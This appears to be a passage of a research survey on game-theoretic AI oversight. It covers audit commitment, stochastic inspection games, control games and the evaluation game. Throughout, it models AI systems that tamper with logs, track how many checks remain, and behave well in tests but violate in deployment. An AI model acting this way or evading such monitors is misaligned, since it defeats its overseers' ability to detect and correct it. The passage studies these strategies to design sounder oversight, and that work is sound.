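At a rate of exactly 20% in the worked example, the system gets 0 whether it violates or complies, but the monitor loses 8.2 if it violates and only 0.2 if it complies. Maschler assumed that an indifferent follower would do what suits the leader. Later authors derived this from the equilibrium itself. If the system violated at 20%, the monitor could raise the rate slightly and make compliance strictly better for the system, so 20% can be the monitor's best commitment only if the system complies at that rate. Von Stengel uses this argument, which is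 sound for a system that calculates exactly. Two papers from 2026 examine how much depends on it.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model people who claim benefits or credit. Each person has a type that entitles them to a certain payment and may falsely claim to be of another type. The principal commits to an audit probability for each claim, pays for each audit, and fines anyone it catches. When the claimants' incentives allow more than one equilibrium, Das, Yu and Zhang assume that they settle on the one that is worst for the principal, which is the opposite of what Maschler assumed.

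Das and colleagues use an example to prove that an exactly optimal audit policy may not exist. Half of the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. The fine for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs 1. If the principal audits fewer than a quarter of the higher claims, everyone claims 2, and if it audits more than a quarter, everyone is honest. At exactly a quarter, the people entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and honesty. In the worst case they all lie, and the principal's payoff is 0.25 per claimant. Just above a quarter, the payoff is close to 1.875 but never reaches it, because the principal can always save a little by auditing slightly fewer claims while staying above the threshold.

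They also prove that the principal can get arbitrarily close to the limit, and give a fast algorithm for finding such a policy with any number of types. The algorithm works because, in equilibrium, everyone entitled to more than a certain amount is honest, and everyone entitled to less makes whichever false claim pays best after allowing for audits. It therefore only has to compare a limited number of policies that put the audit rates just to one side of a threshold.

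Under worst-case behaviour, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts the principal. If the fine doubles, the principal can save money by halving its audit rates without changing any claimant's incentives, as in the worked example's drop from 20% to 10%. Das and colleagues also find that adjusting audit rates to the claims that come in has no advantage over fixing them beforehand, provided that fines do not rise proportionally faster than payments. But a principal with a fixed budget can have too few audits for any policy to work. In the example, if it can afford at most one audit for every four claimants, everyone claiming 2 is an equilibrium however it allocates the audits.

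Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that knife-edge cases like these are typical. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is either a stable fixed choice or an unstable mixed strategy.

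The proof uses the fact that the leader's payoff is linear in its probabilities as long as the follower's response stays the same. If shifting the probabilities one way makes the leader worse off, shifting them the other way makes it better off. A mixed strategy can therefore be the single best commitment only at a point where the follower's response is about to switch. At that point the follower is indifferent between two responses, and the leader would be equally well off under both only by coincidence. Zero-sum games are an exception because any two responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader, which is why the 80% rule in the zero-sum example is stable.

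Commitment still benefits the leader despite this instability. Von Stengel and Zamir had shown that in almost all games, a leader can get nearly the best payoff from a nearby commitment, even if the follower breaks ties against it. But Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader that stays too close to the threshold is exposed to a follower that makes small mistakes. If the monitor checks 21% of tasks, the system expects to lose only 0.1 by violating, so a slightly careless system might still do it. They point to models in which the leader prepares for any response within some margin of the follower's best. In the worked example, a monitor that wants the system to expect a loss of at least 1 from violating has to check 30% of tasks. The monitor then loses 0.3 instead of 0.2, a small increase compared with the loss of about 8 that it avoids.

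A margin matters more for trained systems because, as Wang and colleagues' experiment showed, they may not respond to the expected fine alone. This is also a reason for a committed monitor to be cautious about the theory's recommendation to raise the penalty and cut checks in proportion.

### What the system knows about the policy

Deterrence depends on what the system expects. Suppose the monitor has committed to checking 21% of tasks, but the system behaves as if the rate were 10%, perhaps because it was trained under lighter checks. The system then violates on every task, and the monitor loses 8.1 per task until the system adapts.

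A system that has to infer the rate from its own record may also misjudge it. If it sees which of its last 100 tasks the monitor checked, its estimate of a 20% rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. It would need about 1,600 tasks to reduce that to 1 point. A system with a short record could easily mistake a 21% rate for 17%, and violate. Publishing the rate helps only if the system can read the announcement and has reason to believe it.

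Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker will rarely know the whole audit policy, but argue that the attacker can often learn parts of it, such as which samples get a second look. They treat full observation as a conservative assumption, reasoning that a policy that is robust when some of it leaks will probably be robust in milder conditions. This holds for the zero-sum two-target game, where the 80% rule limits the loss to 0.8 whatever the system knows, but not for the penalty example, where a system that knows less about the checks may violate more. Whether secrecy helps the monitor therefore depends on whether its checks are meant to deter violations or catch them.

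### Keeping up checks that find nothing

If commitment works, the monitor checks a fifth of all tasks and never finds a violation, so it is always tempted to stop checking and save the 0.2 per task. A company can reduce the temptation by taking the decision away from the reviewers. For example, it could fix the review budget for the year and have its software hold back a random fifth of changes until someone signs them off.

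Committing to an inspection rate does not ensure that reviewers inspect carefully. Suppose they still open 21% of changes, but after months without a finding they read quickly and recognise only half of the violations in those changes. The chance of catching a violation falls to 10.5%, so the system's expected payoff from a violation is 2 − 0.105 × 10 = 0.95, and it violates every time. The monitor then loses 9.2 per task. A company could test for this by planting known violations among the changes and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

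In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to a policy, the inspected party complies as long as any inspections remain, and then violates freely.

The smallest case has two software releases and one check. Suppose an undetected violation gains the system 1 and loses the monitor 1, while a caught one loses the system 1 and the monitor 0.5. The monitor's best commitment is to check the first release with probability one third. The system then complies on the first release and violates on the second if the monitor has already used its check. The monitor loses one third on average, compared with two thirds without commitment. The system would not have this opportunity to violate if it could not tell whether the check had been used, so a monitor with a fixed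 number of checks has a reason to hide how many are left.

Many real commitments are partial. A company might promise to check "at least 21%" of changes and leave the rest to its reviewers' judgment. In the worked example this is enough, because the monitor will choose 21% and the system will comply. A promise of "at least 10%" achieves little, since the monitor can still cut its checks to a level at which the system gains from violations. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders that can commit to a set of actions but not to a single action. If the available sets divide the leader's options into successive ranges, its payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than in any equilibrium without commitment.

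### Allocating AI audits as a security game

Kim and colleagues propose using security games, which have already guided patrols at airports and ports, to allocate AI oversight. They suggest three uses. During training, the defender audits the human ratings that shape the model's behaviour, and the attacker is an annotator who submits corrupted ratings. Before release, an organisation assigns its limited number of reviewers to different fields of use. After release, a provider decides which of its models should handle which tasks, since failures are most likely on tasks assigned to the weakest models.

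The second use resembles the two-target game. Suppose an undetected failure causes a loss of 4 in medicine, 2 in law and 1 in coding, and one reviewer can cover one field at a time. If an attacker picks the field that is worst for the organisation, the best policy covers medicine two thirds of the time, law one third, and coding never. The expected loss is 1.33, compared with 2.67 if the reviewer divides their time equally. Coding gets no coverage because an unchecked failure there causes a loss of 1, which is less than the expected loss from an attack on either of the other fields. With a second reviewer, the best coverage is 86% for medicine, 71% for law and 43% for coding, and the expected loss falls to 0.57.

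The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its players are mainly people and institutions, and Kim and colleagues say that security games let them focus on human actors "rather than attributing agency to the AI model itself". In their second and third uses, the attacker can even be nature, which stands for the worst failure that might happen. This is useful for planning, but chance failures do not shift to wherever reviewers are absent, so a policy designed for an attacker will protect against some failures that are unlikely to occur.

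To apply the framework to an AI system as a player, a monitor would also need to know what the system gains from each kind of violation and how much the system can learn about the checks. A security game usually has one attack, whereas a coding system may take shortcuts in hundreds of changes at once. Kim and colleagues note, among other difficulties, that human reviewers and weaker AI models make different kinds of mistakes, and that many tasks do not divide neatly into separate targets.

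They also expect the payoffs to be hard to estimate and to change as models and attackers adapt. In the example with one reviewer, if a coding failure turned out to cause a loss of 3 instead of 1, the organisation's loss would rise from 1.33 to 3, because the policy does not check coding.

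## Theory: oversight over time as a stochastic game

A one-shot inspection game leaves out the effect of the players' actions on later tasks. For example, a coding system that disables a log in March may make its violations harder to find in June, and a reviewer who uses up the month's budget in the first week leaves later changes unchecked. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced a model that covers such cases. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

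### States, payoffs and the value recursion

In a stochastic game, the players act over many steps, and their joint actions change the state they face next. The state contains everything from the past that affects what can happen later. In oversight, it might include whether the logs work, what access the system has and how much review time remains.

At each step, both players know the state, and each chooses an action without knowing the other's choice. Together, their actions determine each player's payoff for that step and the probability of each possible next state (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*). A player may therefore have to accept a lower payoff now to reach a better state later.

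The last part of the model is a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff one step later counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. A discount factor of 0.8 can also represent a 20% chance that the game ends after each step, for example because the company replaces the system.

Shapley's result is for zero-sum games, so the monitor's payoff is enough to describe an outcome. The value of a state, v(s), is the highest average total payoff, after discounting, that the monitor can guarantee from that state. The values satisfy

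v(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + δ × Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × v(s′) ].

Here a is the monitor's action, b is the system's action, and r(s, a, b) is the monitor's payoff at this step. P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum runs over all next states and gives the expected value of continuing. The expression in brackets gives one number for each pair of actions, so it forms a table like the one for a one-shot game. "val" is the value of that table when both players can use mixed strategies. The equation is recursive because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that can follow it.

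For example, suppose a coding system can disable the log that reviewers use to trace its changes. While the log works, the system decides each month whether to tamper with it, and the monitor decides whether to inspect it. An inspection lowers the monitor's payoff by 1. If the monitor catches the system tampering, it saves the log and gains 10. Unchecked tampering changes no payoffs that month, but it permanently disables the log, and the monitor loses 3 in every later month. The discount factor is 0.8.

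Once the log is disabled, neither player has anything left to decide, and the value is −3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = −15. If v is the value while the log works, the table is:

| | System tampers | System leaves the log alone |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor inspects | 9 + 0.8v | −1 + 0.8v |
| Monitor does not inspect | 0.8 × (−15) = −12 | 0.8v |

The solution is v = −2.5, which makes the four entries 7, −3, −12 and −2. A monitor that inspects in half of the months averages −2.5 whatever the system does. The system's best policy is to tamper in 5% of months.

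In larger games, a computer can find the values by starting with a guess, calculating the value of each table, and repeating with the results as the next guess. If the first guess for v in the example is 0, the next three estimates are −0.55, −0.97 and −1.31, and later ones approach −2.5.

If both players considered only the current month, the system would gain nothing by tampering and the monitor would have no reason to inspect. But a monitor that never inspected would lose 12 against a system that plans ahead. A discount factor of 0.5 lowers the best inspection rate from 50% to 22%, because later losses count for less.

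Even a 5% monthly rate of tampering matters, because one success disables the log permanently. If the discount factor represents a 20% monthly chance that the company replaces the system, the system has about an 11% chance of disabling the log before being replaced.

### Policies that need a memory

Shapley proved that in a discounted zero-sum game, both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. The monitor in the example can inspect with probability 0.5 each month and ignore what happened in earlier months.

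Policies this simple may fail when the players care about their average payoff over a very long game. Attia and Oliu-Barton describe two results for such games. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the values, averaged per step, approach a limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Mertens and Neyman then proved that each player can guarantee almost this limit in any game that lasts long enough, though the policy that does so may depend on the game's history.

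The standard example is the "Big Match", which Blackwell and Ferguson solved in the 1960s. In an oversight version, a monitor can launch one full investigation, on a day of its choice. Until then, the monitor scores 1 on each day the system complies and 0 on each day it violates. The investigation fixes the monitor's daily score from that day on, at 1 if the system violates that day and at 0 if it complies.

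If the monitor investigates with the same small probability each day, the system can comply until the investigation happens, after which the monitor scores 0 forever. If the monitor never investigates, the system can violate every day. So no constant probability guarantees the monitor a long-run average above 0. But the monitor can guarantee an average close to 1/2 by making an investigation more likely when there have been many violations relative to days of compliance.

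To follow that rule, the monitor must know about violations on days it did not investigate. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that the general long-run result relies on players observing the payoff at each step. A monitor often cannot observe its payoff, because it does not learn about the violations it missed.

Most oversight games are also not zero-sum. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Fink extended Shapley's existence result to games with any number of players and any payoffs, including cooperative games in which everyone has the same payoff. These games have at least one equilibrium in which every policy depends only on the current state. But they may have several such equilibria with different payoffs, so a state may no longer have a single value.

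### One check for two periods

Some games over time are small enough to solve by hand. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In Dresher's basic game, the inspected party can count the inspections and violates at most once. The state consists of the number of periods left, the number of inspections left and whether the violation has happened.

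The earlier example with two software releases and one check is a two-period game. In a zero-sum version, the monitor scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an undetected one and 0 if there is no violation. A check always detects a violation in its period.

The simplest rule is to check one of the two periods, chosen with equal probability. If the system decides in advance when to violate, the monitor catches it half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.

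But if the system can see whether the monitor checked the first period, it does better by complying in that period. It can then violate in the second period without risk if the monitor has used its check, and comply again if not. The monitor therefore never catches a violation, and it scores −1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of −1/2.

To find the monitor's best policy, the recursion starts from the second period. A complying system with no check left to fear will violate, so that state is worth −1 to the monitor. The state with one check left is worth 0. This gives the table for the first period:

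| | System violates | System complies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks | +1 | −1 |
| Monitor does not check | −1 | 0 |

If the monitor checks the first period with probability y, its average payoff is 2y − 1 against a system that violates in that period and −y against one that waits. Both payoffs equal −1/3 when y = 1/3. A lower y would leave the monitor worse off against an immediate violation, and a higher y would leave it worse off against a system that waits. The best policy therefore saves the check for the second period two thirds of the time.

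Testing this policy on a system that chooses its period by a coin toss and ignores the checks would not show that the policy is better. Against such a system, the equal-chance rule averages 0. The one-third rule averages −1/3 when the violation comes in the first period and +1/3 when it comes in the second, so it also averages 0. The difference appears against a system that responds to what it sees, where the equal-chance rule averages −1/2 and the one-third rule averages −1/3.

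The equal-chance rule checks each period with 50% probability, but the system violates only after seeing that the check has been used, when the chance of detection is zero. The relevant figure is therefore the probability of detection given what the system knows when it chooses whether to violate. Combining per-period detection rates would wrongly assume that the system ignores what it has seen.

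The score the monitor can guarantee depends on whether the system can see past checks. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site inspections, which the inspected party can observe and respond to, from remote surveillance, which it may be unable to observe. If the system in the two-period game cannot tell whether the monitor has used its check, the equal-chance rule guarantees the monitor an average score of 0. Hiding the check therefore improves the monitor's best guaranteed score by 1/3. A coding system might learn about past checks from reviewers' comments, delays before approval or notes it keeps between tasks, so a company would have to control all of these to keep the checks hidden.

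### Longer games and repeated violations

The same recursion solves longer versions of Dresher's game. With n periods, m checks and the same scores, where m is less than n, the monitor's best guaranteed average is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. For two periods and one check, this is −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3. The following table compares the best policy with a rule that makes every possible set of checks equally likely, when there are enough checks for half the periods:

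| Periods | Checks | Chance of checking the first period, best policy | Average score, best policy | Average score, equal-chance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 36% | −0.27 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 10 | 43% | −0.15 | −0.50 |

The equal-chance rule does not improve with a longer series because the system can wait until the last period, when it knows from counting the checks whether one remains. Half the time none does, and it violates safely. The best policy makes this less likely by saving checks for later periods. Von Stengel shows that a monitor with a single check should be twice as likely to use it in the last period as in any earlier one. In a ten-period game, the probability is 2/11 for the last period and 1/11 for each of the others.

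The extra weight on the last period depends on the penalty. If the monitor scores h instead of 1 for catching a violation in the two-period game, it should check the first period with probability 1/(2 + h), and its average payoff is −1/(2 + h). When h is 0, catching a violation only stops it, and the equal-chance rule is optimal. When h is 10, the monitor checks the first period only one time in twelve, and its average payoff is −1/12. A larger penalty makes an unused check a stronger deterrent, so the monitor has more reason to keep it.

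Von Stengel generalises Dresher's game to a system that can violate several times and gain a different amount each time. If a violation goes undetected, the system keeps what it has gained and the game continues, but a caught violation ends the game.

The recursion treats each number of missed violations as a separate state. Von Stengel proves that the monitor still doesn't need to know this number if the penalty for each caught violation is a fixed multiple of what the system would have gained from it. The monitor's best policy then depends only on how many periods and checks remain.

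If penalties are not proportional, the monitor cannot choose the right probability of checking unless it knows which violation comes next. Suppose two periods and one check remain, and a caught violation scores 1 whatever was at stake. If the next violation would gain the system 1 when undetected, the monitor should check now with probability 1/3. If it would gain 3, the probability should be 3/7. A company that retires any system it catches, however serious the violation, may have this problem.

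Violations can also be linked over time even when the monitor's policy does not depend on them. One of von Stengel's examples has three periods, one check and up to two violations, each worth 1, with a penalty of 1. The system violates in the first period with probability 5/12. If the monitor did not check in the first period, the system can violate in the second with probability 1/3 regardless of what it did before. It does equally well by violating in the second period with probability 4/7 if it complied in the first, and never if it violated. Both policies produce a violation in the second period one third of the time, so a monitor that knew only the rate for each period could not distinguish a system that spreads out its violations from one whose choices are independent.

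The recursion also saves computation. With 20 periods and 10 checks, the monitor can place its checks in 184,756 ways, but the best policy specifies a checking probability for at most 231 combinations of periods and checks remaining.

### What each player can see

Shapley's model assumes that both players know the current state. But a monitor may not know whether the system has disabled a log, and a system may not know how many checks are left. In a partially observable stochastic game, each player instead receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state. A policy maps a player's whole history of observations to the probabilities of its actions. *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020) uses such a game to model a defender and an adversary in systems where computers control physical equipment.

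In this model, the defender has only its own observations. The adversary has its own observations and also knows the policy the defender has committed to, but it does not see the defender's observations or the exact state.

A policy needs the history because one observation can mean different things at different times. Suppose the monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has disabled the log. An automatic test raises an alert in 50% of months when the log is disabled and in 5% of months when it works. After one alert, the probability that the log is disabled rises to

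(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%.

After a second alert in a row, the probability rises to 92%, if the state has not changed between the alerts and they are independent given the state. After a month without an alert, it would have fallen from 10% to 5.5%. The monitor's response to an alert should therefore depend on what came before.

Such a probability is called a belief. With a single decision maker, the belief summarises everything in the history that matters for future choices. In a game, the belief also depends on the other player's policy. The monitor's initial 10%, for example, reflects an assumption about how often the system tampers with logs. If the system now tampers more often and the correct figure is 20%, the probability after one alert is 71% instead of 53%.

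The system may choose when to tamper based on what it thinks the monitor has seen, so the monitor also has to consider the system's beliefs. The monitor may then need more than a single probability for each state to choose the best action.

This makes the game much harder to solve. If a monitor sees either an alert or no alert each month, there are 4,096 possible histories after one year and more than 16 million after two. Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that even with full observation, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always find the long-run value of a zero-sum stochastic game in time that grows only polynomially with the game's size. Ramasubramanian and colleagues cite a proof that with partial observation, finding an optimal policy over an unlimited period is NP-hard even for one player, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

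Ramasubramanian and colleagues make the problem manageable by limiting each player's memory. They represent a policy as a finite state controller with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the current internal state and the latest observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next internal state. For example, a monitor's controller could have a normal state and a suspicious state. An alert would switch it to the suspicious state, where it checks every change, and a clean check would switch it back.

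Once both controllers are fixed, they and the environment form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A computer can calculate the chain's long-run results. Ramasubramanian and colleagues use these calculations to search for a good policy for the defender, and consider how to improve it by adding internal states.

The limit on memory weakens the guarantee. The best policy with two internal states may be much worse than the best with ten, and a policy that works against every adversary with two states may fail against one that remembers more. In Dresher's game, a system benefits from waiting only if it can keep track of the monitor's checks. A company that tests its monitor only against systems with little memory could therefore overestimate how well the monitor's checks work.

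### Two aims in one payoff

A principal usually wants a system to be useful as well as safe. The recursion needs one payoff at each step, so the principal has to combine the two. A common way is to subtract a weighted measure of harm from a measure of usefulness:

payoff = usefulness − w × harm.

The weight w is the amount of usefulness the principal would give up to avoid one unit of harm. If usefulness is the number of good code changes and harm is the number of undetected violations, a weight of 100 means the company would give up 100 good changes to prevent one undetected violation.

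Suppose a company can deploy its coding system with strict or light checks. With strict checks, it gets 100 good changes a day and no undetected violations. With light checks, it gets 1,000 good changes and nine undetected violations. If each undetected violation is weighted as the loss of 100 good changes, both options score 100. At a weight of 90, light checks score 190 and are clearly better. At 110, they score 10 and are clearly worse. The company's choice therefore depends heavily on a weight that it may have no precise way to set.

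The combined score also doesn't show how many violations go undetected. At a weight of 100, every mixture of the two options scores 100, whether the company averages zero undetected violations a day or nine. If it can accept at most three, it is better to state that limit directly. It could then use light checks on one day in three, for an average of 400 good changes and three undetected violations a day. But this limits only the average, since days with light checks would still have nine.

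A single weight also treats every unit of harm alike, so nine edits that skip a test count the same as nine that expose customers' data unless the measure of harm separates them. A weighted average can also give a small chance of disaster the same value as frequent minor harm, although the principal may view them very differently.

In a zero-sum game, the weight also affects what the principal assumes about the system. If the system gains whatever the principal loses, it would give up a violation to prevent more than 100 good changes. A real system might care only about the violations. The resulting policy still guarantees a minimum combined score, but it may use resources to protect usefulness from a system that isn't trying to reduce it.

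Ramasubramanian and colleagues instead maximise the probability of meeting requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. For example, a company could require that no unreviewed change ever reaches the login code and that every bug report eventually gets a fix. This avoids having to specify how much usefulness is worth a given loss of safety. But the requirement is either met in full or not met, so one neglected bug report counts as a failure just as an unreviewed change to the login code does.

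### Control games

A control game is a stochastic game in which a developer chooses how to deploy and check an AI system on the assumption that the system will act against the developer. *Games for AI Control* (Griffin et al., 2024) models the deployment of an untrusted AI model as a multi-objective, partially observable stochastic game.

The developer, as principal, chooses the monitor's policy before the system acts. The state might include what the system has already changed, what access it has and how much review time remains. The monitor sees reports and the results of its checks, while the system sees its tasks and whatever they reveal about the monitor. The developer wants a policy that gives an acceptable combination of safety and usefulness even when the system plays its best response.

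Treating the system as an adversary lets the developer plan for the worst case without forecasting the system's behaviour. In the two-period example, the one-third rule guarantees an average of at least −1/3 against any system that can make one violation, whatever its reasons. The developer cannot use this result to estimate how often an actual system will violate.

The developer still has to describe correctly what the system can do and see. If the developer believes that the system cannot observe past checks, it will choose the equal-chance rule and expect an average of at least 0, but if the system can see them, the average may be as low as −1/2. A developer that does not know whether the system can see past checks can use the one-third rule, which guarantees an average of at least −1/3 in both cases. Leaving an action out of the description can be even more serious, since a guarantee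 about code changes is of little use if the system can also alter the records of which changes passed review.

Planning for the worst case also uses resources when the system is harmless. In the log example, a monitor that inspects in half of the months loses a discounted total of 2.5, even if the system never tampers. A monitor that never inspects loses nothing with a harmless system and 12 with an adversarial one. A developer comparing only the average payoffs of these two policies would inspect only if it thought the chance of an adversarial system was above about 21%.

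## Theory: how a fixed-policy estimate misses the system's response

A developer that does not want to plan for the worst case can forecast from what the system has done so far. Let m be the monitor's policy, a the system's policy, and L(m, a) the monitor's average loss under those policies. Suppose the developer has recorded the system's behaviour, a₀, under its old checks and is considering new checks, m. The fixed-policy estimate of the loss is L(m, a₀). Once the system has adapted fully, the loss is L(m, a*(m)), where a*(m) is the system's best response to m.

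*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction for predictions that change what they predict. If a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it expects a default, default becomes more likely. The paper separates a new model's loss on data that arose under the old model (corresponding to L(m, a₀)) from its loss on the data that will arise once the bank uses it (corresponding to L(m, a*(m))). In this framework, applicants need not respond optimally, but the same model must always produce the same data. A system that keeps learning under unchanged checks would break that condition.

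### A game with one player left

Holding the system's policy fixed removes the system as a player. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this exactly for stochastic games. If all the other players follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with one player. Its payoffs and transition probabilities are averages over what the others do, and its optimal policy is that player's best response. If the others' policies also depend on a memory that the player cannot see, the problem becomes partially observable. The result fails once the others change their policies, which Garrido-Merchán points out happens in every training run where several players learn at once.

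In the log example, suppose the records show tampering in 2% of months. A monitor that solves the one-player problem treats that rate as fixed, so its best policy is never to inspect, with an expected discounted loss of 1.1, compared with 2.5 for inspecting in half of the months. But a system that responds to the absence of inspections will tamper in the first month, and the monitor will lose 12.

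The calculation also gives the monitor no reason to randomise, because a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state. Randomising helps only against a player that can respond, and the estimate holds the system's policy fixed.

### Which way the estimate errs

In a zero-sum game the system gains whatever the monitor loses, so its best response is the policy that makes the monitor's loss as large as possible:

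L(m, a*(m)) = max over a of L(m, a) ≥ L(m, a₀).

The estimate therefore cannot exceed the worst-case loss. It equals that loss if the recorded policy is also a best response to the new checks, and is otherwise too low. Each policy the company tests gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but testing more policies does not give an upper bound unless one of them is a best response.

Outside zero-sum games, the system maximises its own payoff, which may or may not hurt the monitor. In the basic inspection game, where checks on more than 20% of tasks deter the system, a monitor that checks a share y while the system violates on a share x has an average loss of

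L = y + 10x(1 − y).

Suppose the monitor checks 30% of tasks and the system complies. Because the records contain no violations, the estimated loss if checks are cut to 10% is 0.1. After the cut, however, the system violates on every task, and the loss is 9.1. Similarly, a monitor that has been checking 10% of tasks has found violations in all the tasks it checked. It estimates that the loss from checking 30% would be 7.3, but the system would then comply and the loss would be 0.3. The penalty example had the same structure, except that the forecaster held the monitor's behavior fixed rather than the system's.

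### Tuning checks to old behaviour

The error tends to grow when a company uses the estimate to choose among policies. Choosing the policy with the lowest L(m, a₀) favours policies whose weaknesses the old behaviour did not exploit. In the two-target example, the monitor therefore put every check on the target the system had been attacking, which left the other unchecked.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, provide a case in which the ranking of two audit policies reverses. They simulate a firm that reports a measure of its own conduct in 12 rounds, with 1,000 people covered each time. One version of the firm overstates the figure by 5 percentage points in every round. Another knows which audits are scheduled, reports honestly in those rounds and overstates by 5 points in the rest. Burnat and Davidson multiply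 the size of each misstatement by the number of people it covers and add up the results over the unaudited rounds:

| Audit policy | Firm that always overstates | Firm that knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Four audits at regular intervals | 400 | 400 |
| Two scheduled audits, then an audit every round once one finds a gap | 200 | 500 |

An auditor with records only of the firm that always overstates would choose the escalating policy, which halves the exposure. That policy is worse against the firm that knows the schedule, because the two scheduled audits find nothing, so the extra audits never start and ten rounds go unaudited instead of eight. The benchmark includes no payoffs or best-response calculations, so a better-designed firm might do more damage than either of these firms.

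### Testing too few policies

A company may test its monitor against several system policies and plan for the worst result. Adding a policy can raise the estimated maximum but never lower it, so this helps, but the estimate still covers only the policies that someone thought of. In the two-period example, testing against a system that chose its period by a coin toss could not distinguish a good checking rule from a bad one, and adding more such systems would not have changed that.

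Burnat and Davidson's simulations include a firm that gets past audits without knowing when they take place. It overstates by the same 5 points, but bases its report on 100 people instead of 1,000. The auditor allows for sampling error, and with the smaller sample its tolerance widens from 3.1 points to 9.8, so the overstatement passes every audit and would still pass if all 12 rounds were audited. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 people catches this firm at the first audit, though it would also flag an honest firm that has only 100 people to report on. If the auditor had tested its original rule only on the firm that reports on all 1,000 people, it would have found that every audit detects the overstatement.

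The same problem arises with AI monitors. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins et al., 2026) finds that the choice of test policy can make a monitor look stronger than it is.

### Treating tests as a sample of use

Suppose a system completes 300 test runs without a violation. If each run independently had a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate in tests is below about 1%. It can extend this bound to use only if it assumes that runs in use come from the same distribution as the test runs. If the system behaves differently in use, the 300 clean runs put no limit on its violation rate there.

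More runs do not remove this gap. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can interfere with an AI system but waits until they see that an evaluator has certified it. The evaluator stops inspecting after certification and cannot revoke the certificate. Before certification, the evaluator's observations have the same distribution as they would for a system with no attacker, so no test can tell the two apart.

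Suppose the evaluator certifies harmless systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and certification allows H further runs. Singh proves that the attacker can add at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

violations on average, where v is the violation rate under interference and p is the ordinary rate. With 10,000 runs, v = 5%, p = 0 and a 95% chance of certifying a harmless system, this comes to 475 violations. Extending the tests from 300 clean runs to 3,000 lowers the bound on the violation rate in tests to about 0.1%. The 475 stays the same, as long as harmless systems still pass 95% of the time.

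Singh's attacker may be someone outside the system, but the proof uses only what the evaluator can see, so it also covers a system that changes its own behaviour after certification. The proof's conclusion no longer follows if the monitor keeps checking during use and can withdraw the certificate.

### The evaluation game

Singh's attacker knows when testing has ended, but Kovařík and colleagues' evaluation game also covers a system that doesn't know this. In the game, a developer runs 1,000 tests and then uses the system for 10,000 tasks only if the tests showed no violations. There is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned. In the simplest version, a misaligned system gains 1 from each violation in use and nothing from complying or being rejected.

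If the system can tell tests from use, it complies in every test and violates on every real task, so the tests reveal nothing about its behavior in use. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to violate with the same probability, q, in both. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because a copy of the system working on a real task cannot remember having finished the tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a system that could distinguish a simulated environment from the real one might hide its intentions until after deployment.

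The system then expects to get away with

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × q × 10,000

violations. This is greatest when q is about 1 in 1,000. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that such a system has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and that it then commits ten violations on average. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer should therefore reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%, and not to less than 1 in 20,000 as in the fixed-rate argument. The expected number of violations in use, calculated before any tests, is 1.8 instead of 0.002.

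A smaller version shows how the error grows when a developer adds tests. Suppose the system faces k tests and then a single real task, and again cannot tell them apart. It passes the tests and then violates with probability

q(1 − q)ᵏ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − q = kq, so the best q is 1/(k + 1). With one test, the system violates half the time. A developer that has observed this rate might forecast the effect of more tests by keeping q at 1/2:

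| Tests | Chance of passing, forecast | Chance of passing, best response | Passes and then violates, forecast | Passes and then violates, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 39% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 99 | effectively 0 | 37% | effectively 0 | 0.4% |

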